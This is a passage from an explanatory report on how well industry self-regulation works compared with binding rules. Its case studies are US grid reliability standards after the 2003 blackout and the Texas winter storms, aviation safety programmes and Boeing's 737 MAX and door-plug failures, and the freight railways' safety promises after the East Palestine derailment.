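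The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how NERC relied on peer pressure and companies' common interest in keeping the network running to try to get them to comply. Its regional councils covered virtually all the electricity supplied in the United States and Canada, so it didn't have the oil industry's problem of companies staying out. But members voted on the rules, and their dues funded NERC. NERC and its regional councils audited companies irregularly, and a company that did badly in an audit didn't have to fix anything.

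According to a history published by NERC, a 1977 blackout in New York City led Congress to let the federal government propose its own reliability standards. These would also have been voluntary, and the government never proposed any.

### Trees in Ohio

At 3:05 pm on 14 August 2003, the network in northern Ohio still met NERC's central rule. Investigators later calculated that it could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures, including the one that happened next, when a high-voltage line owned by FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, touched a tree and shut down.

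FirstEnergy's operators didn't notice when the first line hit a tree and failed, because their alarm software had stopped working and nobody had told them. A second line failed at 3:32 after hitting another tree. Ten minutes later a dispatcher realised that the alarms weren't working. Soon after 4 pm the failures spread across the Northeast, and about 50 million people lost power, some for four days. The estimated cost in the United States ranges from $4 billion to $10 billion.

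ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why* quotes NERC's president, Michehl Gent, who thought that either somebody had broken the rules or the rules were wrong. Both turned out to be true. NERC identified seven breaches, four of them by FirstEnergy. The company failed to make its system safe again within 30 minutes, warn its neighbours, use its software for analysing failures or give its operators adequate monitoring equipment. The other three involved the regional coordinators that were supposed to oversee companies like FirstEnergy.

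Three of FirstEnergy's biggest lines failed because of trees, yet NERC's standards contained no specific requirements for trimming trees. Other rules were so vague that FirstEnergy could interpret them to fit its inadequate practices. NERC and the industry had known that some standards were vague and had been slow to fix them. The task force blamed the companies that drafted and voted on the standards at least as much as it blamed NERC.

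It also found that several causes of the 2003 blackout were "strikingly similar" to those of earlier ones. Investigators had made recommendations after every major blackout since 1965, but the industry had not done enough to act on them.

The task force concluded that clear, compulsory standards might have prevented the blackout from starting. That seems reasonable, at least for tree trimming, because a company that trims too few trees keeps all the savings, while a blackout mostly harms people in other companies' territories. Being connected to the same grid did not solve this problem any better than sharing a reputation had in the example of the ten chemical plants.

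Some regions had stronger forms of self-regulation. Many western companies required compliance with the standards in their contracts for buying wholesale power. In the Northeast, companies that broke the rules faced increasing scrutiny from their peers and the public. The task force thought both methods had helped, but it made legislation the most important of its 46 recommendations.

NERC wanted a law too. The industry was being broken up into competing businesses, and many people in it no longer expected the voluntary arrangement to last. INPO did not have this problem when it started, because its members hardly competed.

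### What the 2005 Act changed

The Energy Policy Act became law in August 2005. It let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate electricity trade, choose one organisation to write binding reliability standards. FERC chose NERC. A standard needs the commission's approval, and the commission can also order NERC to change one (FERC, 2024).

Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4* reports that FERC approved the first 83 standards in March 2007. From 18 June that year, companies that broke them faced fines of up to $1 million a day, according to ElectricNet's *Mandatory Reliability Standards Enforceable For First Time Starting June 18* (2007). NERC had become a supervised self-regulator, like FINRA in stockbroking.

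It is hard to tell from blackouts alone whether this worked. The two great north-eastern blackouts were 38 years apart, so even two decades without another would prove little. Cold weather is a better test because it severely strains power stations every few years.

### Winter advice that plants could ignore

In February 2011 a winter storm left more than 3 million Texans without power. FERC warned that power plants and gas producers had not properly protected their equipment against the cold. Utility Dive reports that the findings eventually became voluntary recommendations for plant owners. Richard Glick, who later chaired FERC, told Governing that the recommendations had been weakened and that few companies followed them.

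Ten years later, in February 2021, it happened again on a larger scale. A storm cut off power to over 4.5 million Texans, some for up to four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, cites an estimate of more than 700 deaths from the storm, many of them linked to the power cuts.

Glick blamed Texas's regulators and its grid operator, ERCOT, for ignoring the advice. But the 2005 Act had given FERC the power to order a binding federal standard, and plants still had none for winter preparation when the 2021 storm arrived, so the government backstop was of little use against the cold.

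The ten years after 2011 are the best evidence in this case against relying on voluntary measures. The companies had specific advice and a recent disaster to learn from, yet plants failed to prepare. The 2021 storm was more severe, so the difference in damage does not measure the harm done by ignoring the advice, but the storm's severity cannot explain the lack of preparation.

### How the winter standard was made

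In 2022, NERC drafted EOP-012, a winter standard for power plants. Owners have to work out how cold it can get at their plant and prepare the equipment to run at that temperature. If a plant falls short, its owner must have a plan to correct the problem or justify an exemption.

FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-3 and EOP-012-1* (2023) approved the first version in February 2023 but told NERC to strengthen it. The industry voted down a revised draft, and NERC's chairman publicly expressed disappointment (NERC, *Board Urges Action on Cold Weather Standard*). In June 2024, before the first version had taken effect, FERC (2024) approved a second and ordered more changes.

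The third version shows how the process works. According to NERC's *Project 2024-03 Revisions to EOP-012-2*, NERC invited comments for 30 days in the summer of 2024 and asked for nominations to the drafting team. The team wrote a draft, NERC held a technical conference on the difficult points, and the industry then voted. A standard normally needs 67% approval, and NERC reports that this one got 44.54%, only about two points more than in the previous ballot.

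Before 2007, a demanding rule would probably have failed without the industry's approval. But FERC had set a deadline for this standard, so NERC's board used a special power to go ahead without that approval. NERC filed the standard in April 2025. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025) approved it in September, and it took effect on 1 October.

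The failed votes suggest that the industry would not have adopted this standard by itself. They don't prove that companies were trying to avoid spending money, since some of their objections may have been sound. Wind turbines, for example, can lose output when ice forms on their blades, and their owners say there is no commercially viable remedy.

Regional bodies do most of the checking. Sikes, in *Periodic Data Submittals for EOP-012-3*, describes how plant owners in one region submit compliance data through an online system. Owners still do some of the assessment themselves, as chemical companies did in the early years of Responsible Care, but NERC can check their work. In its *2025 Cold Weather Data Collection and Analysis Informational Filing* (2025), NERC said it needed to review whether some southern plants had calculated their extreme temperatures correctly. About 3% of winter generating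 capacity was under a correction plan.

### How plants did in later storms

The table compares four bouts of severe weather. The outages are the most generating capacity that was unexpectedly unavailable at one time.

| Storms | Unplanned outages | Effect on supply | Winter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 61,305 MW in Texas and the south-central US | Over 4.5 million Texans lost power | None |
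| December 2022 | 90,500 MW on the eastern grid | Operators cut 5,400 MW of demand in the Southeast | Awaiting approval |
| January 2025 | 71,022 MW on the eastern and Texas grids | No forced cuts | In force |
| January–February 2026 | Similar to January 2025 | No significant disruption to the main grid | Stricter version in force |

The 2021 and 2025 figures come from NERC, the 2022 figures from Power Magazine and the 2026 assessment from FERC. The 2021 figures cover a much smaller area than the 2025 figures, so the raw numbers greatly understate how well plants did in 2025. Outages were also more than a fifth lower in January 2025 than in December 2022, even though the 2025 figure includes Texas.

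Binding rules may not fully explain this success. RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Review January Winter Storm Performance* reports that the grid also came through the Arctic storms of January 2024 without a major incident. EOP-012 was not yet in force. Owners knew the standard was coming, so some may have prepared early, and Texas had introduced its own compulsory measures after 2021. Owners may also have prepared simply because the two previous disasters frightened them.

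Another reason for caution is that NERC itself found in its 2025 filing that forced outages over the whole winter of 2024–25 were consistent with past performance. Plants may have become better at coping with extreme cold without becoming more reliable in general, or grid operators may have become better at managing when plants fail.

Good evidence supports the second explanation. Utility Dive lists several things that helped in January 2025, including batteries, better coordination with gas suppliers and earlier decisions to postpone maintenance on power lines. None of these depends on whether a power plant has insulated its pipes.

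FERC partly credits the winter standards for the grid's performance in 2026, but it also credits emergency orders from the Energy Secretary that made extra power available. The grid also benefited from a gas system that held up well, and EOP-012 does not apply to gas producers.

In Texas, ERCOT's *Post-Event Report Winter Storm Fern* (2026) lists compulsory winter preparation and inspections among the main improvements. But ERCOT estimates that large customers, mostly cryptocurrency miners and oil and gas sites, cut their demand by about 9,000 MW at the Monday morning peak. That was more than a tenth of what total demand would otherwise have been.

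Some plants still did badly. Goggin (2026), a consultant who testified to Congress, found that a quarter of gas-fired capacity in SPP, a central region, was out of action at the peak. In the region PJM runs around the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic, 12% of gas capacity and 18% of coal capacity was out. Wood Mackenzie judged that gas and coal plants had performed well nationally. Both findings can be true, because total output can rise a great deal while many plants fail. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, called the storm "a near-miss event".

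FERC and NERC wrote the main reviews of these storms, and both have an interest in showing that their standards work. Nobody seems to have compared plants that had to change their equipment with similar plants that did not. The comparison would have to allow for regression to the mean, since many of the plants with correction plans will have just had an unusually bad winter. FERC's *Reliability Standard Updates* (2025) says NERC must now report every two years on whether the standard is effective. Those reports would be a good place to make the comparison.

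## Aviation: shared safety programmes and the Boeing 737 MAX

The electricity industry had rules for decades before anyone could punish a company for breaking them, but US aviation has had a powerful regulator all along. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine an airline, ground its planes or suspend a pilot's licence, and the industry's voluntary safety programmes have developed alongside those powers. The FAA has also let employees of Boeing, the country's biggest aircraft maker, check parts of Boeing's aircraft on the agency's behalf. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, according to ch-aviation, a trade news service.

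### Reporting a mistake without a penalty

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after a misunderstanding between its pilots and air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. NASA (2021) notes that a United crew had misunderstood in the same way six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines. The nuclear industry had the same weakness before the Three Mile Island accident, where nobody had told the operators about the similar failure at Davis-Besse.

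In April 1976 NASA and the FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. It has collected more than 2 million reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs 1,000 feet too high. No harm results, but the pilot has broken a rule. The pilot sends a report to NASA, where at least two analysts read it and look for the underlying hazard. If the report falls into one of seven urgent categories, they can alert the FAA, according to the pilots' association AOPA. General Aviation News (2019) adds that NASA destroys the original report and usually removes the airport's name as well as the pilot's. The rest goes into a searchable database.

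An FAA regulation, which NASA (2016) quotes, bars the agency from using these reports to punish anyone. If the FAA learns about the climb from radar instead, it will normally waive the penalty, because it takes the report as a sign of a constructive attitude. NASA says the waiver applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and the FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the reporter's name still attached.

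The FAA provides much of the money for the reporting system, but NASA runs it. The FAA can end a pilot's career, whereas NASA has no power over pilots, so they risk little by telling NASA the truth. NASA (2017) says it pays for the system's director, partly to protect the system's independence. According to AOPA, about 42% of reports have nothing to do with rule-breaking, so immunity is clearly not the only reason people file them, though it probably matters a good deal for the other 58%.

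This is nearly the opposite of the workplace safety press releases that Johnson studied, which worked by naming offenders. The difference makes sense because inspectors had already found the violations in the press releases, while often only the crew knows about a misheard instruction. A factory manager who saves money on machine guards is also not usually the one who gets hurt, but a pilot has as much reason as the passengers to avoid a crash, so good information may be enough to change what pilots do.

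Individual airlines run similar programmes with the FAA. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 of them at 262 operators, covering mechanics and ramp workers as well as flight crews.

It is very hard to tell how many accidents this reporting has prevented. More reports about an airport may mean it has become more dangerous, or only that its users have become more willing to report. Because ASRS is open to everyone in US aviation, there is also no comparison group.

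### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

A run of crashes in the mid-1990s led to more ambitious cooperation. The White House set up a safety commission in August 1996, and in February 1997 the commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, as Matthews (2007) recounts in *A Stellar CAST*. The airlines' trade association, the main pilots' union and Boeing had already founded a joint safety team in January 1997, according to *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* by Bozin, who worked for the trade association. The founders must have known that the commission was about to report, so they acted voluntarily but under some government pressure.

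The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) brought the industry and the government together. It ranks types of accident by fatality risk, which it measures in full planeloads of people killed. A crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and a crash that kills 20 of 200 people counts as 0.1. A plane that runs off the runway without killing anyone counts as 0, however expensive the damage.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) covers 65 accidents to US airliners with a combined fatality risk of 13.9 planeloads. It ranks failures of parts other than the engines first, then loss of control in flight, then crews flying a working plane into the ground.

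The ranking helps CAST decide where a safety measure would do the most good. Suppose loss of control kills three planeloads of people in a decade, and a new training course would prevent a third of those deaths. The course would save one planeload if every airline adopted it, but only about half a planeload if half of them did. CAST therefore needs to track how widely airlines have adopted each measure as well as how effective it is. Airlines adopt the measures voluntarily, though the FAA can turn a good one into a regulation if they don't.

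### How much of the improvement was CAST's

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the fatality risk on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits this to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

Flying was also getting safer worldwide. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, cites an academic study's figures for a passenger's risk of dying each time they board a plane.

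| Period | World risk of death per boarding | Fall from the previous decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 53% |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 42% |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 52% |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 66% |

The worldwide risk roughly halved every decade, including before CAST existed. At that rate, 50% of the US risk would have remained after ten years. Only 17% did, so the United States seems to have done unusually well.

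There are two reasons to discount this somewhat. CAST began after some unusually bad years, so regression to the mean would have produced part of the fall. The US total was also only 13.9 planeloads over 23 years, or about 0.6 a year, so a single crash can change the result a great deal.

The measure changed as well. The original goal was to cut fatal accidents per million flight hours by 80%, according to a report from 2000 by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. The 83% refers to fatality risk, which can fall even if the number of fatal accidents stays the same, as long as each one kills a smaller share of the people on board. Fatality risk is arguably the better measure, but the 83% figure does not show that the industry met the original goal.

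However, comparing the United States with the world could understate what CAST achieved. Airlines everywhere fly much the same aircraft, so an American safety measure can spread abroad and improve the world figures too.

Evidence about particular measures is more convincing than the total. AeroSafety World (2009) reported that no crew had ever flown a plane with a working terrain awareness and warning system into the ground. The airlines that installed the system first may have been safer anyway, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain the absence of any such crashes. But the equipment would work equally well if a regulation had required it, so this is better evidence for the equipment than for voluntary cooperation.

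The US record has since worsened. After a deadly collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington, accident investigators judged the FAA's response to their recommendations inadequate, according to the German trade publication airliners.de (*NTSB stuft FAA-Reaktion auf Sicherheitsempfehlungen nach Reagan-Kollision als unzureichend ein*). CAST is now part of a broader body, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team.

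### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

Boeing helped to found the industry's safety team in 1997. Its own factories and design offices work under a different arrangement, known as delegation.

In the 1920s, Congress first allowed the government to delegate some aviation safety checks. A 2005 rule let whole organisations take them on, and Boeing received this authority in 2009. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the report of an expert panel that finished its work in 2024, explains that more than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays these employees, but when they do this work they are legally distinct from the company and have to follow the FAA's policies.

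The FAA writes the rules and Boeing's employees only check whether Boeing has followed them, so this is not quite supervised self-regulation. The case for the arrangement is Kidd's general point about regulation, that people inside an industry know more about it than officials do. The obvious risk is that Boeing will use the next pay review to penalise an employee who delays a profitable plane.

Investigators blamed the 737 MAX crashes on new software that Boeing had developed for the plane, Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. The software could push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

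Boeing and Congress both responded as though delegation had been part of the problem. Boeing gave its employees who acted for the FAA a new way to report undue pressure, and later moved their unit away from the design engineers. Congress ordered outside experts to examine whether Boeing could make reasonable decisions on the FAA's behalf. These responses do not prove that a government engineer would have caught the flaw. The FAA shares the blame either way, because it chose what to delegate and was supposed to supervise the work.

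In 2019 the FAA took back one of the powers it had delegated to Boeing, the right to issue airworthiness certificates for 737 MAX jets. This certificate is the last step before delivery and confirms that a particular plane is safe to operate. The FAA then inspected every new MAX itself, but such inspections would have done little to catch the original fault. The faulty software was part of the approved design, so an inspector comparing a finished plane with that design would have found nothing wrong.

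### What Boeing changed by itself

Boeing had been discussing safety management systems for a decade by then. These systems are much like those that became compulsory for offshore oil companies in 2010. In 2009 the FAA asked the industry whether to require them. Boeing replied that it expected them to improve its own safety only slightly, and that companies would ideally adopt them voluntarily, "obviating the need for regulatory action".

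In 2015, Boeing promised to adopt a safety management system as part of a settlement of several enforcement cases with the FAA. The system did not begin operating until June 2021, after both 737 MAX crashes, according to *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

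The company moved much faster once it was in trouble. A committee of its board spent April to August 2019 reviewing how Boeing designed aircraft, and before the end of the year Boeing had announced several changes:

- The board created a permanent committee on aerospace safety and began to consider safety experience when choosing directors.
- All the company's engineers would report to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive.
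- A new product safety organisation would answer to the chief engineer and the board's safety committee.
- Employees could use an online portal called Speak Up to report concerns confidentially.
- The chairman and the chief executive would be different people.

In 2020 Boeing's board gave itself the power to take back bonuses from executives who were negligent about safety, and in 2021 the company appointed a chief aerospace safety officer. No law required the 2019 changes, but shareholders had sued over the crashes. The panel took its list from the settlement of that lawsuit, so the description may be too favourable to Boeing.

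These changes affected the organisation chart, the rulebook and the pay scheme, and some were weaker than they looked. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022.

### What the 2020 law required

In 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA to make safety management systems compulsory for companies that both design and build aircraft. Each system had to include a code of ethics stating that safety is the organisation's highest priority.

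The Act also required the FAA to pay more attention to human factors, meaning how pilots understand and respond to a plane's controls and warnings, and to train its own experts in the subject. The panel describes Boeing's human factors work on the 757 and 767 cockpits as the gold standard, and says the company's expertise later eroded as it reorganised, cut staff and moved its headquarters.

The Act's clearest effect on a plane came years later, with the MAX-7, the smallest version of the 737 MAX. The FAA approved it in August 2026, after almost a decade of review (FAA, 2026). Before that, Boeing had to update the flight-control software and the crew-alerting system, and redesign the engine's anti-ice equipment. The FAA says these changes address both the Act and NTSB recommendations. The agency carried out or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls and human factors. Boeing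 may have intended to make some of these improvements anyway, but it could not sell the plane without them.

The rule on safety management systems also took a long time. The FAA proposed it in January 2023, and it came into force on 28 May 2024.

### What the expert panel found

The Act also created the expert panel, which included specialists from NASA and the FAA. It began work in March 2023, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long.

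It found that some of the reforms had helped. The new structure gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with the employees who worked for the FAA, and safety training had become more practical each year. But those employees could still be penalised through pay or furloughs, and some said their managers had started to treat them differently or given them assignments they had not asked for. Some engineers had a new supervisor on paper but still reported to the old one.

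Employees did not have much trust in Speak Up either. They doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their manager about a problem, but managers did not consistently pass these reports on to the safety management system. A manager could also be assigned to investigate a complaint from their own department. NASA's reporting system was designed to avoid this by sending pilots' reports to people who have no say over the pilots' careers. In Washington state, Boeing, its machinists' union and the FAA already had a joint reporting programme of the kind airlines use, and the panel wanted one at every Boeing site.

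Boeing also could not show whether its reforms were working. The panel asked for measures of whether employees who acted for the FAA were now better able to make sound decisions, and Boeing supplied none. It counted how many people had completed safety training but did not measure how much they had learned. In August 2023 it changed the words "we make safety our top priority" in its safety policy to "safety is our foundation", although Congress had told the FAA to require a statement that safety comes first.

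The FAA was also criticised. Its staff described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing and overruled both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's delegated employees without consulting them. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepts all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone.

Most of this evidence consists of interviews and staff surveys, which cannot show whether Boeing's planes had become safer or more dangerous. The panel was not asked to investigate particular accidents, although one happened during its review.

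### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug came off the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 14,800 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a door-sized panel that fills an opening some airlines use for an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely.

The plane was three months old. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug on 18 September 2023 to reach some damaged rivets, and someone closed it the next day without putting back the four bolts that held it in place. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) explains that none of the specialists who normally did this job were on duty at the time. Boeing's procedures required a written record whenever workers removed an installed part. Nobody made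 one, so no inspector knew that the plug needed checking. The plug moved up by fractions of an inch on each flight until it came loose.

Boeing's instructions for removing parts had been causing problems for at least ten years. The company had tried to correct them and the FAA had accepted the corrections, but workers still did not follow the instructions reliably. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA".

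Boeing's voluntary safety management system did not prevent the accident on Alaska Airlines flight 1282. Boeing had begun a risk assessment of the instructions for removing parts, but had not finished it when the plane left the factory. None of the production workers whom investigators interviewed could say what a safety management system was. The sample was small, and the NTSB abandoned a larger survey because of a strike, so it could not judge Boeing's safety culture as a whole. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* recommends that an independent panel do so.

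### What was in force when Boeing built the plane

Boeing had reorganised itself and Congress had passed a law well before September 2023, but the details do not show that both measures are ineffective. They support a narrower conclusion.

| Safeguard | Position in September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Boeing's own reorganisation | Largely in place since 2019–22 |
| Voluntary safety management system | Running since June 2021, without formal FAA oversight |
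| Compulsory safety management system | Proposed, but not in force until May 2024 |
| FAA audits of Boeing's quality system | In force |
| FAA's final check of each 737 MAX | In force since 2019 |

The accident is a fair test of Boeing's voluntary reforms, which had been running for at least two years. They had changed who reported to whom at head office but had not yet fixed a known problem on the factory floor. In a 2024 statement, the Senate Commerce Committee used the panel's findings to argue for a safety management system "with teeth".

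The compulsory system began almost five months after the door plug came off, so the accident does not test it. FAA inspectors had not yet started monitoring the voluntary version, and those interviewed had not been trained to do so. The law can be blamed in part for being slow, since more than three years passed between the Act and the rule.

But other legal safeguards were in force, and they failed too. The FAA regularly audited the quality system that was supposed to produce the missing record. The NTSB found that the FAA's audits and records were poorly suited to spotting recurring problems, and asked it to keep records for more than five years and let inspectors use them. A pattern that develops over ten years is hard to detect in records that cover only five. The FAA had also taken over issuing the final certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, so it must have certified the Alaska Airlines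 plane as safe to fly.

A stricter law alone would probably not have been enough, because somebody still had to notice that workers were skipping the paperwork and insist that Boeing fix it. Boeing's managers and the FAA's inspectors both had the opportunity to do so.

### The production cap

The FAA responded much more forcefully to the door plug than it had to the paperwork. It limited Boeing to 38 new 737 MAX jets a month, a cap that Catchpole and Shepardson (2026) call unprecedented in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*. It also demanded that Boeing produce a plan to fix its quality problems. Boeing chose six measures to track and refined them with the FAA. The measures include workers' proficiency, hours spent redoing work on each plane, and the number of jobs unfinished when a plane leaves the factory.

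A production cap is a much stronger incentive than the FAA's fines. Ryan (2026), in *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*, reports a $3.1 million fine for production and safety violations on the 737, which is far less than the price of a single plane. A cap of 38 planes a month, instead of the 47 that the FAA now allows, lowers the limit by more than 100 planes a year. Similarly, at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, a $40,000 fine changed little, but a shutdown got the top managers replaced.

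The cap was not always what limited Boeing's production. The 2024 strike stopped most production for seven weeks, and in 2026 a shortage of wings slowed the move to 47 aircraft a month, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. Boeing may also concentrate on the six measures and neglect whatever they leave out, as BP did when it tracked its injury rate and overlooked the danger of explosions.

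The FAA began to raise the cap in October 2025. A Boeing spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had followed safety guidelines and performance goals set with the agency. The cap reached 47 in May 2026, and Boeing hopes to go to 52 next.

Boeing has also regained the right to certify its finished planes. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 jets in alternate weeks. The FAA found that the two organisations produced comparable results over eight months (FAA, 2026), and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume certifying all 737 MAX and 787 jets.

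Alternating weeks was a sensible test because the factories and workers stayed the same and only the inspectors changed. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own, and may have been more careful than usual. Matching results could also mean that both groups miss the same defects. The FAA's final checks had not caught the missing bolts in 2023. The agency says its inspectors will now have more time to look for defects earlier in production, when someone could have seen that the bolts were missing.

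Problems with records have continued. In November 2026 the FAA ordered inspections of 787s because records of some production checks were missing, which raised concerns that lightning could ignite a fuel tank (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*). The case resembles that of the door plug, though missing records do not prove that anyone skipped the work. The FAA must also complete an audit of a new 737 assembly line before Boeing can deliver planes from it (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

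The Transportation Department's inspector general has opened an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). After a 2024 audit, the FAA promised improvements with deadlines as late as March 2028. Boeing got its certification powers back about 20 months before the last deadline.

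## Freight railways after the East Palestine derailment

Congress passed a law the year after the second 737 MAX crash, but it has not passed the bill that senators wrote after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. Within weeks of the derailment, the largest US railways had promised a series of safety improvements. Almost four years have passed, which is long enough to judge what those promises can achieve without the bill.

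### A warning that came too late

Railways use trackside sensors called hot bearing detectors to find overheating wheel bearings on passing trains. NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024) describes how these detectors failed to give enough warning on 3 February 2023. A bearing on a Norfolk Southern train kept getting hotter, but the crew received no warning until the train passed a detector in East Palestine, when the axle was about to break. The crew began to slow the train, but 38 cars derailed, including 11 tank cars carrying hazardous materials.

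The NTSB said the warning came late because the temperature inside a bearing is hard to measure accurately, the detectors were too far apart, and Norfolk Southern's procedures did not make up for either problem.

Three DOT-111 tank cars, an old and weak design, broke open and caught fire. The fire heated five other cars that held vinyl chloride, a toxic chemical used to make plastic. Three days later, the local official in charge of the emergency had those five cars blown open and their contents burned, which sent a huge dark cloud over the town. The NTSB found that this was unnecessary and that the official had relied on incomplete and misleading information from Norfolk Southern and its contractors. The company had rejected three other ways of removing the chemical.

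The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, also said that Norfolk Southern repeatedly tried to interfere with the investigation, according to ABC News' *NTSB chair says Norfolk Southern interfered with derailment probe*. If the company had investigated its own accident, it might well have told the public that the burn was unavoidable.

Nobody died in the derailment, but Axios' *Overheating bearing blamed for Norfolk Southern derailment in Ohio* (2024) reports that Norfolk Southern agreed to pay $310 million for damages and that the clean-up would probably cost it more than $1 billion in total.

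### What the railways promised

The Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade association, announced the promises in March 2023 on behalf of all seven Class I railways, the largest US freight railways. Six of them had nothing to do with the accident. But TribLive reported that AAR's president, Ian Jefferies, said "public trust must be restored through action", so the industry evidently saw its shared reputation as damaged.

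LP Gas' *Rail industry to implement new safety measures* describes the first three promises below, and Safety+Health's *Railroad association announces new safety measures* describes the fourth.

- The railways would install about 1,000 more hot bearing detectors on key routes, aiming for an average of one every 15 miles. Routes with similar technology, such as sensors that listen for failing bearings, were exempt.
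- They would stop a train and inspect it whenever a bearing was more than 170°F hotter than the outside air.
- They would work together on analysing readings from several detectors in a row, to find bearings that were heating up but had not yet reached the limit.
- All seven would join a federal system in which railway workers can report near misses in confidence, much as pilots report theirs to NASA.

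More detectors should help. For decades the railways had allowed gaps of up to 40 miles between detectors on key routes. A train travelling at 50 miles an hour takes 48 minutes to cross a 40-mile gap but only 18 minutes to cross a 15-mile one, so a bearing has much less time to fail unnoticed. Allan Zarembski, a railway engineer at the University of Delaware, told Fortune (2023) that the changes would probably be "pretty effective", although the existing detectors already prevent all but a handful of derailments each year.

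A line with one gap of 10 miles and another of 20 meets the target for average spacing, but a train moving at 50 mph would still go 24 minutes between readings on the longer stretch. The Spokesman-Review notes that two of the detectors on the route into East Palestine were only 10 miles apart, and the warning still came too late.

The industry's new temperature limit would have made no difference at East Palestine either, because Norfolk Southern already used it and still did not stop the train in time. Other railways had different limits, so the promise may have made some of them stricter.

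Analysing trends is more promising. Suppose a bearing is 50°F hotter than the air at one detector and 120°F hotter at the next. Both readings are under the limit, but if the bearing keeps heating at that rate, it will be 190°F hotter than the air by the third detector. A railway that compares the readings can stop the train at the second detector.

### How far they kept the promises

A year later, the industry campaign group GoRail announced that the railways had met or exceeded all their commitments. But according to AAR's progress report, which Progressive Railroading summarised, the railways had bought and installed "hundreds" of detectors, with more to follow in 2024. That is a substantial share of the roughly 1,000 they had promised, but not all of them. Norfolk Southern had promised 200 of its own.

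The railways would probably have installed some of those detectors anyway. AAR's *Freight Railroads Announce Key Safety Measures in Drive to Zero Accidents* says that all the Class I railways had already reduced their detector spacing well below 40 miles in recent years. AAR meant this as evidence of good faith, and it may be, but it also makes it harder to credit the promise with every detector installed since.

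The railways also lowered the bearing temperature at which they must take a car out of service, from 200°F to 170°F. The progress report dates the change to 1 July 2023, but according to a fact sheet from AAR (2026), a revision with the same two figures took effect on 1 July 2025. The second revision may have extended the first, or one of the dates may be wrong. If the rule were a federal regulation, anyone could look up its official text and date.

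The promise about near misses should be the easiest to verify, because it only requires checking whether each railway has joined the federal system. GoRail's general claim of success doesn't establish that all seven did. Membership is also a poor measure of how many workers can use the system, since a railway could enrol a single depot and call itself a member.

All these progress reports come from the industry, so they have the same weakness as the self-assessments that chemical companies sent to their trade association in the 1990s. Minnesota's legislature wanted an outside view and in 2024 ordered a study of how widely railways use the detectors and how well they work. The resulting *Wayside Detector System Study* (2025), by the Minnesota Department of Transportation, also estimates what the equipment would cost smaller railways, which were not part of the Class I railways' promise. It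 includes a legal analysis of federal pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state rules. Pre-emption may prevent states from regulating the detectors themselves, even if Congress does not act.

The railways had little power to fix other problems. The NTSB wants DOT-111 tank cars out of hazardous materials service sooner than planned, but chemical companies and leasing firms own most tank cars. A promise by the railways does not bind these owners, though a law could.

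### Why the accident rate cannot settle it

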